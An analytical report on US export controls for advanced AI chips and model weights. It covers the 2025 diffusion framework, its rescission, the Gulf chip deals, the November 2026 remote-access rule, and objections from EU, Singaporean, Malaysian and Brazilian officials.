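- Buildings and networks: meet the American government's "High" security standard for cloud systems, with a certificate from an approved outside assessor every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
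- Staff: vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude people who had worked for a tier 3 government, army or intelligence service, and look more closely at former employees of companies based there.
- Supply chain: stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from tier 3 companies, and on equipment that American telecoms regulators had listed as a security risk. The company had to disclose joint ventures with tier 3 firms and all but very small investments from them.
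- Transport and disposal: record who held the chips at each stage of delivery, report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days, and make sure that retired chips could not go to forbidden uses.
- Customers and uses: keep the chips away from tier 3 military and intelligence bodies, and from uses such as censorship or unlawful surveillance.
- Reports: send BIS a count of chips by type and data centre twice a year, keep records for five years, and let officials inspect records and sites.

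National validated end users also had to give BIS a list of current customers and show that they could verify their chips were still in the approved country, perhaps by timing how fast the chips answered signals from nearby secure servers. Signals take longer to travel farther, so a quick reply shows that a chip is nearby.

Much of this resembles IAEA safeguards, including the regular accounts and the visits to check them. The main difference is that under Article III of the NPT a state declares its nuclear material to an international agency, whereas here a company would have declared its chips to a foreign government, with a private assessor certifying its security. An Indian or Brazilian regulator would have had no formal part in checking data centres on its own territory.

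The duties also applied to American clouds, but American companies could probably meet them more easily. Large American providers already worked under similar standards, as CSIS points out, whereas many tier 2 companies had bought cheaper Chinese networking equipment that they would have had to replace. BIS gave everyone until January 2026 to meet the rules on physical security, cybersecurity and staff.

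### Model weights

The framework was also the first export rule to control the weights of the most advanced AI models. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. By default, BIS would refuse a licence for any recipient based outside tier 1. The rule also applied to foreign developers, since it covered weights trained outside the United States on chips under American control.

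BIS treated weights more strictly than chips because weights are easy to copy, and having them makes it easier to strip out the protections that stop a model from helping to make weapons. Companies based in tier 1 could store weights in tier 2 countries if the facility met the rules on physical security, cybersecurity and staff. A bank in Jakarta could still use the best American models over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on such access.

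BIS exempted published model weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. It also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal them. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

The exemption gave tier 2 developers a reason to publish their models, though CSIS doubts that many could have used it. They would probably have had to rent computing power for such a large run, and a cloud company would have had no way to check beforehand that a customer would publish the weights, so a cautious provider might have refused the job.

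The chip limits alone would not have stopped a tier 2 country from training a model with 10²⁶ operations or more. An allocation of 49,900 H100s, run as a single cluster at peak speed, would reach that total in about 23 days. Real training would take perhaps three times as long, which is still only a few months. A buyer with one year's chips from the small-order exception would need almost two years at peak speed. BIS banned validated companies from training such models in tier 2, or for customers based outside tier 1, without its permission. For ordinary licence holders, it relied mostly on the size of the allocation and on its expectation that the leaders would soon be using clusters many times larger.

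### Three buyers

Suppose in 2025 a university in Chile wants 1,500 H100s, a national cloud company in Indonesia wants 60,000, and an American cloud company wants to spread its one million around the world.

The university's order comes to about 23.7 million TPP, under the 26.9 million limit for small orders, so it needs no licence. The university buys directly from an exporter and signs a certificate. The order would cost about $38 million at the price per chip that CSIS's figures imply. The university could buy about 200 more chips before January. To buy more than that, it would have to wait until January or apply for a licence under Chile's allocation. A state-owned university might have less room. BIS counted purchases at the level of the ultimate parent, so other public bodies might share the same limit. If the university preferred Nvidia's newer B200, 1,500 of them would come to about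 54 million TPP, twice the limit.

The Indonesian company's 60,000 chips come to about 950 million TPP, which exceeds Indonesia's whole allocation of 790 million even if nobody else in the country has bought any. Indonesia's government could seek an agreement with Washington to double the allocation, which would cover the order if other Indonesian buyers wanted no more than about 39,800 chips. The company could instead apply to become a national validated end user. The ceiling for that status was a few chips short of 60,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third. The company would have to remove its Chinese networking equipment and pass a review by several US government departments, and it could not train a model above 10²⁶ operations in Indonesia without permission.

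The American company becomes a universal validated end user. It must keep at least 500,000 chips in the United States. It can put up to 250,000 in tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use the full amount. Any other chips it places abroad must go to tier 1 allies.

Those 70,000 chips would be more than Indonesia's entire basic allocation, and they would not count against it. Several American companies could each place as many there, so Indonesia could host far more chips than its unvalidated companies could own. Indonesian customers could rent them, but the owners would answer to BIS. A validated Indonesian rival could hold 320,000 chips in the country by 2027, so the framework did not always favour the American company. But the rival first had to be validated, and the American company could take its customers during any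 delay.

### Malaysia and the shrinking cap

BIS published its limits for three years ahead to give the industry some certainty, but a fixed total of TPP covers fewer chips as each chip gets more powerful. CSIS calculates that the country allocation of 49,901 H100s would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s. It estimates that the allocation would cover about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027, extrapolating from the research group Epoch AI's finding that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years. By the same estimate, a small buyer's 1,700 H100s would become about 220 of the 2027 chips, and a validated company's 320,000 would become about 41,000.

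The country's loss would be somewhat smaller than the drop in chip numbers. By BIS's measure, 13,200 GB300s do as much arithmetic as 49,901 H100s while using less electricity, so the country would have no less computing power than before. But it would fall behind tier 1 countries, whose companies could buy every new generation without limit. CSIS recommended revising the thresholds every year. BIS planned yearly reviews, but only to set the allocations for the years after 2027.

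The smaller number of chips was also a practical problem for countries already building data centres. CSIS expected Malaysia to be the hardest hit. It had about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. Nearly half of the planned capacity was for the newest Nvidia chips, in liquid-cooled racks that each hold 72 GB300s and draw up to 130 kilowatts. Malaysia's whole allocation would fill about 183 of these racks, using roughly 24 megawatts of the 1.7 gigawatts or so planned for such chips. A validated Malaysian company could fill about 150 megawatts at the 2027 ceiling, so using the rest would take about eleven such companies.

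The framework also restricted the expected tenants. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to lease 628 megawatts by 2027. As a Chinese company, it could not get a licence for the chips. It could rent computing power from a validated company to run models, but not to train the largest ones. Oracle, an American cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. To stay within the 7 per cent limit, it would have needed about 14 times as much computing power worldwide as it installed in Malaysia, and CSIS thought its Malaysian plans would probably exceed the limit. Some of the demand would have moved to tier 1 countries, and Australia was the most likely to gain in the region.

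Owners could put older chips in the new buildings, but would then have paid for cooling and power equipment they did not need. Many had borrowed heavily and were counting on quick rent to repay the loans. While a local company waited for validation, an American cloud company with universal status could move in at once. CSIS therefore expected Malaysian data centres to lease space to American providers, and those providers' customers to find it harder each year to switch providers.

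## What has Washington asked for chips since it dropped the framework?

The diffusion framework set out how many chips a company or government could have if it accepted certain security duties. When BIS dropped the framework in May 2025, it promised a replacement without setting a date. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons. The new duties would have "stifled American innovation", and the country groups would have harmed relations with dozens of governments "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, promised to share American technology with "trusted foreign countries", but did not name them or explain how a country could earn that trust.

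The restrictions aimed at China stayed. When it announced the end of the framework, BIS also warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. Because the framework's ceilings never took effect, most tier 2 countries could keep buying as many chips as they liked. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia still needed licences under the older rules, so their governments had the most to negotiate about.

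### A rule nobody enforced

The framework stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally removed it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required BIS to send it to both houses, which can use a fast procedure to strike down new rules.

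Commerce replied that the press release only began a process and told the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, agreed that the rescission was still only a plan and that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. But it found that the order not to enforce the framework was final. Because the order applied to every exporter and suspended the licensing and reporting duties, GAO concluded that it was a rule, subject to the law on submitting rules to Congress.

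The decision changed little in practice, because BIS kept to its policy, but it left exporters exposed. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the framework was still legally in force and that the government had five years to bring a case, so companies had to consider whether officials might later penalise sales made in the meantime. The framework's terms were suspended by press release four months after BIS published them, and buyers' governments had no signed text to hold Washington to, which a 123 agreement would have given them.

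Dropping the framework also caused doubt about an older restriction. Since November 2023 BIS had required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a parent in China or another embargoed country, even if the company itself was elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the requirement on 31 May. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that Commerce had partly suspended the control when it stopped enforcing the framework (FDD, 2026). The guidance let firms keep using chips they had already bought, which FDD took as a sign that American companies had made illegal sales.

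### Chips for the Gulf

Trump was touring the Gulf when BIS made its announcement. On 15 May 2025 he and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, presented plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw up to 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate data centres there. Press reports at the time described a preliminary understanding that the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American firms.

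These quantities exceeded the framework's limits. By its measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips counts as almost four H100s, so G42's share in a single year would equal about 380,000 H100s. Even a validated company in tier 2 could have held only 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2027.

In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. This was partly a security measure, because it would keep the Gulf from gaining computing power faster than the United States did. The framework's limits on American cloud companies had the same purpose. The Emirates also promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to protect the chips from diversion. They had already pledged in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years, about two and a half times their annual output.

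Saudi Arabia's terms took longer to settle. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, announced in May 2025 that it would buy 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips as a first step. In November the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, visited the White House and raised an earlier investment pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. On that visit the two governments signed an AI partnership and declared that they had finished negotiating their 123 agreement, so reactors and chips were part of one larger negotiation.

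A day later Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent in other chips. Each company's allowance equals about 132,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the framework's basic three-year allocation for an entire country. Both companies had to meet what Commerce called rigorous security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor. Commerce did not publish the requirements, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are strict enough, as they could with the framework's 19 paragraphs of duties.

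The Gulf deals therefore combined all three kinds of concession. The companies accepted safeguards, the governments aligned some of their rules with Washington's, and both countries promised to invest in the United States. The investment distinguishes these deals from the nuclear bargain. A country buying a reactor pays the company that builds it, but Article IV does not mention investing in the supplier's economy. Kenya or Bangladesh could accept the same security duties as Abu Dhabi, but neither could promise to match its own data centres with equally large ones in the United States.

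In December 2025 Trump also said that Nvidia could sell its H200, which has the same computing score as the H100 but more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. A rule in the Federal Register in January 2026 capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped for use in the United States, and barred their production from taking factory capacity away from American orders. The Chinese buyer also had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The cap and the customer checks are safeguards of a kind, but the 25 per cent payment has no security purpose.

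### Dealing with one country at a time

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published five days before the announcement, considered this approach and three alternatives. It distinguished three aims in exporting AI chips: control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage over other governments. The framework tried to balance them, whereas separate deals with each country would put leverage first.

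The case for such deals is that many governments badly want chips, and the United States has other legitimate requests to make of them. Carnegie researchers thought Washington should press the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries. It could ask India to lower trade barriers, buy less Russian oil and gas, and act against chip smuggling. Negotiators can also adjust the terms to each country, whereas the framework's allocation was uniform.

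The paper's main objection was practical. Four departments can each vote to refuse a licence or add conditions. The Biden administration needed months to help arrange a partnership between Microsoft and G42, and it never reached a wider agreement with the Emirati government. Negotiating with dozens of countries at once while deciding thousands of applications without an overall policy would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all".

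Officials would also have to know what the chips were worth to each side. If they asked too little, the United States might give up an important technology for larger soybean purchases, and if they asked too much, a government less convinced of AI's strategic importance might turn to China. The paper preferred keeping country groups and improving them. It proposed adding the rest of the European Union, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, telling other governments that they could earn promotion, and giving India a higher limit. It also proposed cutting the licence-free allowance from 1,700 H100s to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect the allowance for each.

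Washington authorised the first large purchases by G42 and Humain about six months after Trump's tour, so the negotiations were not as slow as the Carnegie paper warned they might be. But two rich monarchies that wanted the same thing were an easy test, and their deals are weaker evidence of what would happen if Washington demanded a separate deal from every country that wanted a large data centre. The best-known concession was investment in the United States, whereas the paper had advised asking for a break with Chinese technology.

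### Export packages and Pax Silica

Outside the Gulf, the administration relied more on encouraging exports. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose packages for foreign markets. Each package has to include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies can get diplomatic support and help from federal loan and guarantee agencies.

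The programme offers finance but no extra right to chips, since packages remain subject to export controls. Washington asks customers to buy American products at every level. Russia's Rosatom sells reactors in much the same way, with fuel and state credit in one contract. The programme comes closer than Washington's other measures to Article IV's promise to help others use a technology, but companies choose the countries and will look for customers who can pay. In February 2026 officials added an initiative to include partner countries' own AI firms in the packages, which gives those countries a reason to join beyond buying American products.

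Washington asks for political alignment more directly through Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025. The first signatories alongside the United States included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026 and India in February. The signatories agreed to reduce risky dependence on single suppliers and to keep sensitive technology from "countries of concern", which in practice means mainly China.

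Five of these signatories (Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the Emirates and India) had been in tier 2 of the framework, but Pax Silica placed them alongside Washington's closest allies. The declaration is not binding and includes no chip allocations, licence exemptions or inspections, so a signatory gains only standing and perhaps a better hearing when it applies for a licence.

### The draft of early 2026

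In late February 2026, Commerce tried to turn its deal-making into a general rule, sending other departments a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". The draft would have required companies to get American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). That would have included exports to Japan, France and the other tier 1 allies.

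Under the draft rule, larger orders would have faced stricter conditions. Small orders would have had a light review. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed its government to give Washington assurances. For 200,000 or more, the requirement under consideration was either foreign investment in American data centres or security guarantees, according to Reuters, which had seen a document describing the plan (*US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

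If these chips were GB300s, 200,000 of them would come to about 15 times the framework's basic country allocation. The draft would thus have offered a much higher ceiling than the framework, and to any country willing to meet the terms. It also made explicit a choice that the Gulf deals had left vague, apparently letting governments offer money in place of security guarantees for the largest orders. But a new data centre in Texas does nothing to stop someone stealing chips or model weights from one in Jakarta. Investment might still help if the aim is to keep most computing power on American soil.

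Commerce said on 5 March that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach behind the Saudi and Emirati deals and would not return to the "burdensome" Biden framework. It withdrew the draft on Friday 13 March. An American official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead in AI while protecting national security. A worldwide licence requirement that could be avoided through deals was close to what the Carnegie paper had warned against, but there is no public evidence that the paper's argument caused the withdrawal.

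### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a new rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally removes most of the diffusion framework, including the controls on model weights and the exceptions that supported the country allocations. BIS kept one exception, for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made chips. BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

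That was an unusual way to present an agency's own regulation, and it followed a public quarrel. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A foreign government seeking chips therefore had to consider several departments, and an understanding with one might not hold with another.

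The rule reinstates the licence requirement for the Gulf, Central Asia and the other places that BIS controlled in 2023, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS justifies the additions by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The phrase means that chips sold legally to buyers in these countries are more likely than usual to end up with someone who could not have bought them directly, probably in China. It does not specify a rate of loss or a standard that a government could meet to bring its risk back to normal.

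There is some evidence for the concern in Southeast Asia. Singapore's government has confirmed investigating Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Brazil is a less obvious choice. A 2025 Carnegie analysis predicted that if Washington tightened controls on Southeast Asia, smugglers would move on, perhaps to India or Latin America, and officials would have to keep adding countries. Brazil's inclusion fits that prediction, though it could also be a precaution.

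Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new licence for these five countries, as long as the exporter reports the transactions, which Stan says it must do monthly. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in a Malaysian data centre without the framework's 7 per cent limit, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence. The framework held American companies to the same security standards as validated foreign firms, whereas the new exclusion mostly requires a company to be American. That may lower the risk of smuggling, since BIS can fine or prosecute an American parent in the United States, but it gives the host government no way to qualify its own companies.

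Companies in other countries that the framework had placed in tier 2, such as India, Poland and Switzerland, can again buy any number of chips without a licence, provided that they have no parent in an embargoed country and do not rent large amounts of computing power to firms with such a parent. The framework limited every country except those on a list Washington trusted, while the 2026 rule limits only those on a list it distrusts.

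The limit on renting is the larger legal change. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the earlier position to a 2009 BIS opinion that cloud computing was not subject to export controls. Under that position, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 for use in Shanghai could still rent one in Malaysia. BIS now requires a licence to supply or transfer chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or with a parent there. It has not declared renting itself to be an export.

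BIS defines a large amount as more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That is equivalent to only about 200 GB300s, too few to fill three of the racks planned for Malaysia. At peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten months to perform the operations Belfield estimates went into training GPT-4, and more than four years to reach the framework's threshold of 10²⁶. A Chinese company could still rent enough to run models for many customers or train smaller ones, but not to train a leading model in a useful time.

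Suppose a Thai company owns 2,000 H100s and rents 700 to a Chinese developer. That comes to about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the developer rents 100 more, the total rises to 12.6 million and the arrangement needs a licence, even though the chips stay in Thailand. Splitting the order between two sites does not avoid this if the sites are networked to work as one, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The rule also covers later changes of use and applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

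The rule requires data-centre owners to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in embargoed countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or video viewer sees next. A Chinese company can therefore rent far more computing power to recommend videos than to train a chatbot, so data-centre owners have to be able to tell these uses apart.

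Commerce also told governments that it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion. It might respond by restricting their exports to the United States, imposing new licence requirements, or adding to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Import restrictions could hurt industries unrelated to chips, such as furniture making or farming. Nuclear suppliers have also used penalties outside the nuclear trade, as when Washington threatened Taiwan's military protection, but they had usually promised the customer something first. Commerce has not promised countries accused of tolerating evasion that stricter enforcement will restore their access.

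Of the three kinds of exchange, the November rule comes closest to trading safeguards for access. A Brazilian or Thai company can still get chips if it persuades BIS that it will keep them and control who uses them. Alignment counted for less than the Pax Silica signatories might have expected. Singapore had signed the declaration eleven months earlier but got the same licence requirement as Brazil, which had not signed. The rule doesn't require investment, though officials can still bargain for it when they decide on licences, as they did in the Gulf.

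Data centres that already provided large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily reach chips that are already installed abroad, so the threat depends on the owners wanting more chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the main points of dispute to include the 12 million threshold and how the rule adds up linked sites.

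## What have states outside the favoured group objected to?

Governments outside Washington's favoured group have faced two rules. BIS dropped the diffusion framework before its limits took effect, so objections to it concerned harm that had not yet happened. The November 2026 rule is in force, and its licence requirement covers Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

Some governments accepted that there would be a trusted group but wanted to be in it. Others disliked what Washington asked for in return for chips. Washington can satisfy the first kind of government by adding it to the trusted group, but the second would probably still reject the terms if it were moved to a higher tier.

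### A line through the European Union

The European Commission, which conducts trade policy for all 27 EU members, responded on 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued the framework. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected to limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies" and wanted the EU to be able to buy advanced AI chips "without limitations". They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

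They were asking Washington to treat the EU as one buyer, since companies operate across its single market much as they would within one country. Suppose a Portuguese company had wanted to build a large data centre in France. France was in tier 1, but the framework also considered where a buyer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, so the Portuguese company would have needed a licence or validated status. A French competitor could have bought any number of chips. An investor starting an AI company would have had a reason to choose Paris over Lisbon.

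Rhodium Group, an American research firm, describes the tiers as "fracturing the EU's internal market" in *Silent Saboteurs*. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a European technology trade association, complained that the measures also treated NATO allies unequally.

European officials and AI researchers also feared that the controls could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). This fear was probably exaggerated, because the EU's largest shared machines are in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, all tier 1 countries that could have kept buying chips. A Greek laboratory could still have used these machines, as long as it did not get enough computing power to train a model at the framework's frontier threshold.

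The best defence of the line between EU members is CSIS's inference that Washington chose partners whose re-export controls closely matched its own. EU law sets common rules for exporting sensitive goods, but national authorities issue the licences and investigate offences, so enforcement can differ between members. But Washington published no assessment, so the Polish government could not tell what to improve. The line also suited its purpose badly, because a truck can carry chips from Germany to Poland without a customs check. If Polish enforcement was too weak to trust, unrestricted sales to Germany were exposed to the same weakness.

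BIS accepted much of the Commission's view in May 2025, when it said it was dropping the framework partly because of the harm to relations with "second-tier" governments. All 27 EU members can again buy chips without the limits. But Virkkunen had to make the same argument again in June 2026, after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. She wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission, which was assessing what the order meant for European users, added that emergency measures against AI risks "should not be discriminatory against partners".

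### How a country gets off the list

BIS listed Singapore although it had signed the Pax Silica declaration. On 17 November 2026, Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were exploring with American officials how to facilitate "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They defended Singapore as a business hub with a strong rule of law and said it did not condone companies using their association with it to evade other countries' export controls.

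Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a conference in San Francisco the same day that she wanted people to look at the whole relationship with the United States and not "just one part of it, at one point in time". Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server supplier Super Micro, as Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

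That complaint matters if Washington judges countries by how well they stop diversion. Some of the evidence about an American supplier's sales is likely to be in the United States, and Singapore cannot resolve a case without it. American prosecutors may have had good reasons for holding back, such as protecting their own investigation of Megaspeed. The two governments have since agreed to stay in contact about both companies, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

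BIS did not name any Brazilian company or present evidence of diversion in Brazil, as Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*. Brazil is the only Latin American country among the five, according to Lucas (2026) in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*. On 17 November, Jornal de Brasília reported in *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) that the government's first response was to say it was assessing the impact.

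*Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) suggests that the most likely reason for Brazil's listing is a project under construction at the north-eastern port of Pecém, which it links to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. If so, better policing would not help Brazil, because a Chinese tenant with a lease is not smuggling. BIS already limits large rentals to Chinese companies in every country, but it exempts recommendation systems like TikTok's. Washington may have listed Brazil to gain a say over the project.

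The framework set out how companies could qualify for more chips, but not how a country could reach tier 1. A 2025 article in The Diplomat suggested that Israel and Singapore might move up by aligning firmly with Washington against China. Singapore's experience since then suggests that signing a declaration was not enough.

The complaint that nobody knows how to qualify applies more strongly to the 2026 rule, which gives a government no way to qualify its own companies or get off the list.

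### Talks that began after the rule

BIS wrote both rules before inviting foreign governments to comment. On 18 November 2026, the day before the new rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still asking American officials to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule applied to data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he promised to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. Indonesia's government was also reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment.

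Consulting widely has a practical drawback. According to Rhodium Group, Western newspapers reported planned American limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, six months before officials imposed them, which gave Huawei time to stockpile it. A long negotiation over which countries to list would give smugglers similar notice.

This explains why BIS acted suddenly, but not why a government should have no more say than a company in what follows. A ministry will comment on the 2026 rule through the same process as a chip distributor. States without nuclear weapons lost many arguments over the text of the NPT, but they argued before they signed. India could also stay out of the treaty, whereas a country cannot decline to be on an American export-control list.

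Governments have had more success in private. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November the two countries had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, raised the restrictions with Trump at a regional summit in Manila, and also with the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. These talks may produce better terms for one country, but they do not give other countries a text to rely on. Non-aligned governments have long made a similar complaint about the nuclear suppliers' private club.

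### Did the limits hold back development?

The Diplomat's article makes the broadest case against the framework's caps. It describes a world in which the United States and its close allies stay ahead in AI, and therefore in economic and military power, while everyone else remains at least a generation behind. It compares the basic allocation of about 50,000 chips for a whole country over three years with the 100,000 chips in a single data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had just finished.

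Defenders of the caps could answer that few countries wanted so many chips. The Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* notes that small orders, such as those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations, were exempt. Brazil's main public project is a useful test of that argument. Queiroz reports that the science ministry plans to spend about 1 billion reais on expanding a national computing laboratory, which could require thousands of AI chips.

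At five to six reais to the dollar, the Brazilian budget is worth roughly $170 million to $200 million. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100, so the budget would buy at most 8,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. That is less than a sixth of the allocation the framework would have given Brazil. The order would have needed a licence, but BIS would have reviewed it with a presumption of approval. So the caps would not have stopped Brazil's flagship project, and the same was probably true for most poorer countries.

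Malaysia is the clearest exception, because it wanted to sell computing power to the rest of the region. Its basic allocation under the framework was generous for domestic use but far too small for an export industry. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). If the allocation had been divided equally among the 117 projects approved by November 2026, each would have received about 430 H100s, equivalent to fewer than two racks of Nvidia's newer GB300s. This comparison overstates the shortage, since some projects may not use AI chips and American companies' chips would not have counted towards the allocation.

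The 2026 rule has no national cap, but it could still slow that industry. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. Brazil faces a smaller problem, which is that its government could find the money and choose a supplier but still have to wait for American permission, depending on which processors it wanted.

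Days after BIS issued the framework, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable with the best available. It had trained the model on just over 2,000 Nvidia chips with reduced communication speeds. A buyer in tier 2 could have obtained a similar number of chips without a licence by placing one order in December and another in January. The Diplomat concludes that the cap was "not at all a constraint" on developing top models, which is hard to reconcile with the article's other claim that the framework blocked every path to competing.

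Rhodium Group explains DeepSeek's success more convincingly, arguing that the leading developers will adopt efficient methods and use them to build bigger models. A tier 2 country could therefore have trained good models within its allocation and still fallen behind companies that combined the same methods with many times more chips. This hardly matters to a hospital or a bank, which could still have used American models over the internet. It matters much more to a government that expects the most advanced AI to decide military power, and such a government would object even if its universities had all the chips they wanted.

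### Security or a sales advantage?

Queiroz calls the 2026 rule's exemption for American-owned buyers one of its most sensitive points, because Brazil has been offering incentives to attract data centres and Brazilian companies now face an obstacle that their American competitors do not. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries drew attention to the exemption in their statement.

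Washington replies that diversion is real, and the evidence in Southeast Asia is substantial. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its regional subsidiaries. At $25,000 each, that sum would pay for about 300,000 H100s, or six times the framework's allocation for a country, though the actual number would depend on which chips and servers Megaspeed bought. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

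Indonesian officials, responding to an FBI request, raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary there and found server racks without processors, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips. Malaysia's trade ministry was already checking with customs officers whether companies had re-exported chips from the country before BIS published the rule. These allegations all concern one group of companies, and no court has settled them. But they do give BIS a reason to watch Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and it has shown no similar reason for Brazil.

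The evidence also partly supports exempting American buyers, since the main suspect is a foreign company. But the framework had applied largely the same security standards to American and foreign companies. BIS therefore had a more even-handed option in 2026 and, whatever its intent, chose a rule that favours American cloud companies.

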